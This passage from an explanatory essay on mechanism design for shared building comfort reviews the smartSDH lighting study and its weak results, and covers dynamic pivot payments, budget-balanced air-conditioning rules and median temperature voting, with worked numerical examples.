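Both averages fell after the first seven weeks and then stayed roughly level. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues had expected satisfaction to improve, but they concluded that the mechanism did not appreciably benefit its users.

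The data support little more than the conclusion that people did not become happier. The analysis uses 157 survey responses, or about one per person every four weeks, and the people who kept answering in month five may not be typical of the rest. The significance tests appear to treat the responses as independent, although at most 27 people gave them, so the drop is less certain than the reported p-values of 0.017 and 0.027 suggest. The study also had no control group, and a similar office with ordinary switches might have shown the same decline as the daylight changed or people tired of the survey.

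Comparisons with the period before the study are unreliable. Eighteen participants answered a preliminary survey, and their average satisfaction with the office lighting was 4.39, well above any of the later figures. The researchers say this was on a five-point scale, but they describe it as "somewhat satisfied", which would fit a seven-point scale better.

Also, the mechanism maximises total value, not satisfaction with the light. In the office example, moving from Bright to Medium raises the total value from 14 to 16, but two of the three people, Ben and Cleo, like the new light less and would give it a lower score. The points are supposed to make up for this, so the fall in satisfaction with the incentives is the more worrying result.

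Calculated from the chosen settings, the lights used 35.22% less energy over the five months than they would have at constant full brightness, the baseline that gives the largest possible saving. By the same calculation, leaving the lights permanently on the middle setting would have saved 33% without any reports or payments. People's reported favourite settings averaged about 62% of full brightness, so the saving mostly shows that the office had been brighter than people wanted, which a single survey could have revealed.

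The mechanism did not take electricity into account. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues suggest adding the building as another participant, whose cost for each setting is its electricity bill, just as the government can be counted as a participant when a group decides whether to build a bridge. The lights would then be made brighter only if the extra brightness was worth more to people than the electricity it used.

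### Why people lost interest

The researchers' first explanation is that participants found reporting a chore. Several said they were "too busy" to keep their preferences up to date, and voting became more sporadic over time. The researchers also suspected a novelty effect, in which people enjoy a new system for a few weeks and then tire of it. Nearly all of the decline came after the first period, which fits both explanations.

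The system couldn't easily replace people's reports with guesses about their preferences. The researchers compared 276 reports with weather data and found the strongest correlation, 0.27, with solar radiation, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in what people wanted. They concluded that people would have to keep reporting.

The researchers also suggest that the maximum report of 100 points may have been too low. The budget determined this limit, because the hourly wage depends on it. Over the whole study, the researchers gave away $2,900 in gift cards, or about $107 per person. Everyone earned at least 100 points for each hour they were logged in, so if people averaged two hours per working day, they collected at least 594,000 points in total. By this rough calculation, a point was worth at most half a cent, and the strongest preference anyone could express was worth less than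 50 cents an hour. Someone who would pay $1 an hour to avoid dim light could report no more than 100 points, the same as someone who would pay $10. If many people report the maximum, the mechanism works much like a vote.

The page had a button for reporting the maximum with one click, which may have made this worse. Suppose a person loses 20 points an hour from the middle setting and 100 from the dimmest, and presses the button for both. Their report then counts equally against the two, so it does nothing to favor the middle setting over the dimmest. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues show one user who began by rejecting both of the dimmer settings and got the dimmest. Later, this user reported a smaller loss for the middle setting, and the lights became brighter. The researchers describe this as learning to compromise, but the user could equally have been discovering that exaggeration was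 hurting them.

Whenever the total points earned by all participants passed a threshold, the researchers held a lottery in which each person's chance of winning was proportional to the points in their account, rather than letting people exchange points for gift cards at a fixed rate. The proof that honesty is best requires a point to always have the same value. Lottery tickets can meet this condition even for someone who dislikes risk, because in the standard theory of choice under risk, twice the chance of winning a given prize is worth twice as much. This holds only if a point gives the same chance whenever the person earns it. For example, if points stayed in the account after a draw, those earned in the first week would count in every lottery, and those earned in the last week would count in at most one.

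When the group's total points reached a second threshold, everybody got a catered lunch. The researchers meant this to stress that sharing an office isn't a competition, but it gives people a reason to misreport. Suppose Cleo falsely reports that she doesn't mind any of the settings. The lights stay on Medium and she still receives 21 points, but Ana and Ben get 5 more each, because her reported cost no longer reduces their payments. The group's total rises from 62 to 72 and the lunch comes sooner. If all three do this, the total is 90 and the organiser learns nothing about their preferences.

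**Doubts about the result.** Some participants told the researchers at these lunches that they liked the system because the lights had always been too bright. Others insisted that nobody could want them so dim, and seemed to doubt that the system was choosing the best setting for the group. People could see who else was in their zone, but they couldn't easily check the total of everyone else's reports by looking around the room. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues also point out that it is more acceptable to walk into a full office and turn the lights up than to turn them down. Social norms like this favor people who prefer bright light, and they may feel that the system is unfair because it removes that advantage. Calling the dimmest setting "Normal" in an office used to full brightness probably added to the doubts.

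### One decision after another

The smartSDH system treated each stretch of time between two changes as a separate decision. The usual proof then shows that an honest report is best within each stretch if the set of people logged in is fixed, but it doesn't cover the choice of when to log in and out.

The flat wage gives people a reason to stay logged in while they are away. Suppose Ana goes to a meeting for two hours. She earns 21 points an hour if she stays logged in and nothing if she logs out, although the light no longer affects her. If she stays logged in, her old report keeps the lights on Medium, although Bright is worth 3 points an hour more to Ben and Cleo. The web page had to check people's location because they could otherwise have voted from home or left a computer running to collect points. The researchers admit that the check was intrusive, because people had to keep signing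 on from their browsers. Part of the burden that people complained about therefore came from the need to stop them from collecting points while away. Under the pivotal mechanism, someone who is away gains nothing by staying logged in.

The other problem arises when a decision has lasting effects. Lights change instantly, but a heated room cools slowly. Suppose a meeting room heated from 9 to 10 stays warm until 11. Ana is there only for the first hour, Ben is there for both, and Cleo arrives at 10. The table shows how much the warmth is worth to each of them.

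| Person | 9 to 10 | 10 to 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 5 | away |
| Ben | −3 | −3 |
| Cleo | away | −4 |

An organiser who considers only the first hour turns on the heating, because Ana's benefit of 5 exceeds Ben's discomfort of 3. Ana pays 3, for a net gain of 2, and logs out. By 11, the group has lost 5 points overall. Charging for the second hour when it starts doesn't help, because Ana has already left.

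Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extended the pivotal mechanism to decisions like this. The organiser first plans ahead, choosing the action that maximises the group's expected total value from now on. Write a* for this action and a₋ᵢ for the one the organiser would choose now if person i were not there. Person i then pays

pᵢ = [others' value now from a₋ᵢ − others' value now from a*] + δ × [others' best expected future after a₋ᵢ − others' best expected future after a*]

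The first bracket is the ordinary pivotal payment. The second adds the harm that today's action does to the others' future values, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later values slightly less weight. In the meeting room, with δ close to 1, the organiser leaves the heating off because the later losses add up to 7. If the first hour of warmth were worth 12 to Ana, the organiser would turn it on and charge her 3 + 7 = 10 at 9 o'clock. Her net gain would be 2, the amount she adds to the group's total.

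Ana pays for later harm at once, so she can't avoid the charge by leaving. She also can't gain by pretending that she will stay. Suppose the warmth is worth only 5 to her, but she claims that she will be there until 11 and that it is worth 6 an hour. The organiser turns on the heating and charges her 10, so she loses 5. If Cleo comes to the office only half the time, the organiser counts half of Cleo's loss, and the charge would be 8.

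Bergemann and Välimäki treat a person who hasn't arrived, or has left, as being in an inactive state in which every outcome is worth zero to them. Only the person knows when they enter or leave this state, so logging in and out become reports like any others, and people do best to make them honestly too. They also define *efficient exit*, meaning that someone who no longer affects current or future decisions neither pays nor receives anything. They prove that when people's preferences are diverse enough, theirs is the only efficient mechanism that combines this property with honest reporting and voluntary participation at every stage.

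These guarantees are weaker than those for a single decision. A person does best by being honest only if the others are honest too, because the organiser's forecasts rely on everyone's reports. The organiser must also know how likely each person's preferences are to change, and one person's changes must be independent of another's. As with the ordinary pivotal mechanism, people do at least as well by taking part as by abstaining, but they may be worse off than under the old arrangement. The organiser also collects a surplus, as in that mechanism.

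For lights, the second bracket is zero as long as today's setting doesn't affect what people want tomorrow. The dynamic mechanism then amounts to running the pivotal mechanism separately for each period, as smartSDH did, but without the wage. *Efficient Mechanisms with Dynamic Populations and Dynamic Types* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2009) considers a related complication in which people sometimes can't report, like a colleague who is in the building with their phone switched off.

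Heating is the natural use for the dynamic pivot mechanism, the forward-looking version of VCG. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design for Human-in-the-Loop Control of Building Energy Consumption*, Schütte, Hota and colleagues (2019) compared it with their own scheme and with a standard policy that keeps the temperature within fixed comfort limits. In simulations of a sample building, their scheme reduced both discomfort and energy use compared with the standard policy. It also rewards occupants whose participation saves energy, whereas the dynamic pivot mechanism charges people for their comfort. The researchers argue that these rewards would make people more willing to take part. Because all the results are simulated, they don't show whether real occupants would keep reporting their preferences.

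### A balanced budget in a meeting room

Air conditioning raises the same conflict as lighting. In *Policy Design for Controlling Set-Point Temperature of ACs in Shared Spaces* (2016), Tushar, Wang and colleagues, a group of researchers in Singapore, tested a rule in which payments stay among the occupants, apart from the cost of the electricity. They tested it on 30 people, in six groups of five, in a real meeting room of about 15 square metres. *A Fair and Budget-Balanced Incentive Mechanism for Energy Management in Buildings* (2016) describes the same rule and what appears to be the same experiment.

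Every half hour, the occupants choose between making the room one degree cooler, leaving it alone and making it one degree warmer. Limiting the choice to three neighbouring temperatures keeps the reports short, and over several rounds the room can still reach any temperature in the range. In the experiment, people picked one of nine ready-made sets of values, given in dollars. Five of them are enough to show how a group decides:

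| Preference | One degree cooler | No change | One degree warmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooler, mild | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| No change | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Warmer, mild | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Warmer, stronger | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Warmer, strongest | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The organiser subtracts the cost of electricity from each total and picks the highest result, so this group would get a warmer room. The payments follow the reporting mechanism of Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, so honesty is a person's best choice only if the others are honest too, but the payments exactly cover the cost of the electricity. Tushar and colleagues propose a policy in which the building pays for a base temperature and the occupants share the cost of departing from it.

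The researchers also adjusted the fixed part of the payments so that everyone in a group could expect the same net benefit. In one group, the unadjusted rule would have given two people an expected benefit of more than 10 cents each and the other three less than 6 cents each. After the adjustment, all five could expect 6.2 cents. The adjustment is designed to make these amounts equal, so the result checks the calculation more than it shows whether the occupants considered the payments fair.

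To make the adjustment, the organiser needs to know how often each person wants each option. Tushar and colleagues estimated this in a two-and-a-half-hour session in which people only stated their preferences, then used the results in a second session of the same length. The fixed part therefore depends on a person's earlier reports, though not on their current one. Someone who understood this could get better terms in the second session by claiming to be hard to please in the first. Tideman and Tullock had warned against this mistake.

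The rooms had settled at 24 °C by the end of the experiment. In the first group, the total value of the temperature to the occupants was $0.80, compared with $0.20 at a fixed 22 °C, and the cost of electricity fell from 15 cents to 13. Across the groups, the saving averaged about 9%. The people, the room and the temperature changes were real, but the electricity figures came from a computer model of the room. The coordinator entered the reports into the mechanism by hand.

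Here too, the baseline makes the mechanism look better than it is. The researchers started at 22 °C because they expected most people in Singapore to find it too cool, so any sensible way of asking the occupants would probably have raised the temperature and saved energy. The values people reported also far outweighed the cost of electricity. Going from 22 to 24 °C saved about 2 cents, while the smallest value above zero that anyone could report was 20 cents. If most of a group had wanted a colder room, the cost of cooling it would have done little to prevent that.

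Tushar and colleagues propose a better use for points than smartSDH does. A company would credit its staff each month with virtual money, which they could also use to reserve rooms, and people with higher balances would get priority in booking. Spending points on temperature would then lower a person's booking priority, but someone with an empty account might have no say over their room. If people forgot to report, the system would infer a preference from their past behaviour, and phones could send stored preferences when their owners enter the room. These features would reduce the chore of reporting that wore down the smartSDH participants, but the experiment didn't include them. Instead, a coordinator asked everyone for a report every half hour.

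### Prices for comfort, and votes without prices

*Incentive compatible mechanism for coordinated temperature control in multi-occupant buildings* (Gupta, Kar and colleagues, 2015) describes a mechanism that lets occupants buy comfort beyond what the building provides by default. The building sets prices so that self-interested occupants report their comfort honestly, then balances their total discomfort against the cost of energy. The study used a building model based on a test facility, with simulated occupants.

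Gupta and Kar, in *Human-in-the-loop Thermal Management for Smart Buildings*, model each person's discomfort as zero within a comfortable temperature range and, outside it, as the square of the distance to the nearest edge. If three people sharing a room are comfortable at 21–23, 22–24 and 24–26 °C, their total discomfort is lowest at 23.5 °C, where the first and third are each half a degree outside their ranges.

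Under the pivotal formula, the first person pays 0.25, because the other two would have had no discomfort at 24 °C and the third now has a discomfort of 0.25. The third person also pays 0.25 for the same reason, and the second pays nothing. If the first person claimed to be uncomfortable above 22 °C, the room would go to 23 °C and their discomfort would disappear. But the third person's discomfort would rise to 1, so the first person would pay 1, compared with a total of 0.5 in discomfort and payment if they told the truth.

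In a building with several rooms, heat also leaks through the walls, so each room's temperature affects the rooms next to it. Gupta and Kar include this in their model and choose all the room temperatures together. People don't have to state their comfort range as numbers, because the system can work it out from reports that they feel too hot or too cold. The system has to wait for the temperature to settle before collecting these reports, because otherwise people react to a temperature that is still changing.

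Zhang, Lam and Wang, in *Strategy-proof Thermal Comfort Voting in Buildings*, leave out the payments. In their example, three people would like 23, 25 and 26 °C. The first person can lower the average from 24.7 to 24 °C by voting for 21 °C but can't move the median from 25 °C, so Zhang and colleagues recommend the median. Occupants usually rate how warm they feel on a seven-point scale from cold to hot instead of naming the temperature they want, so the system must convert ratings into temperatures. It can estimate each person's ideal temperature and take the median, or take the median rating and convert that.

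Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations, counting a person as dissatisfied if the room felt noticeably warm or cool, defined as more than 1.75 °C from that person's ideal. In one comparison, 18% of occupants were dissatisfied when the system used the median of their estimated ideals, against 8% at the best possible temperature. Errors in the estimates made the median perform worse, and its advantage over a constant setting shrank as the number of occupants grew.

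Their system counts anyone who doesn't vote as feeling neither hot nor cold. If four people in a room of ten say they feel cool and the other six say nothing, the median vote is neutral and the temperature stays where it is. This is reasonable if silence means comfort. But if people are silent because they are busy, as some of the smartSDH participants were, the room stays cool even though everyone who voted wanted it warmer.

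Building engineers have also begun to test systems that use occupants' feedback in working buildings, without payments or a manipulation-resistant vote. *Occupant feedback integrated model predictive control for air conditioning* describes field tests in a commercial building where the system adjusted its comfort targets directly from users' input and used machine learning to plan the cooling. The tests showed that this could improve energy efficiency without making people less comfortable. Occupants could manipulate such a system by exaggerating, as they could if it averaged their requests, but only if they cared enough to do so. In smartSDH, the harder task was getting people to report at all, which may be why engineers have put more effort into collecting feedback than into encouraging honesty.
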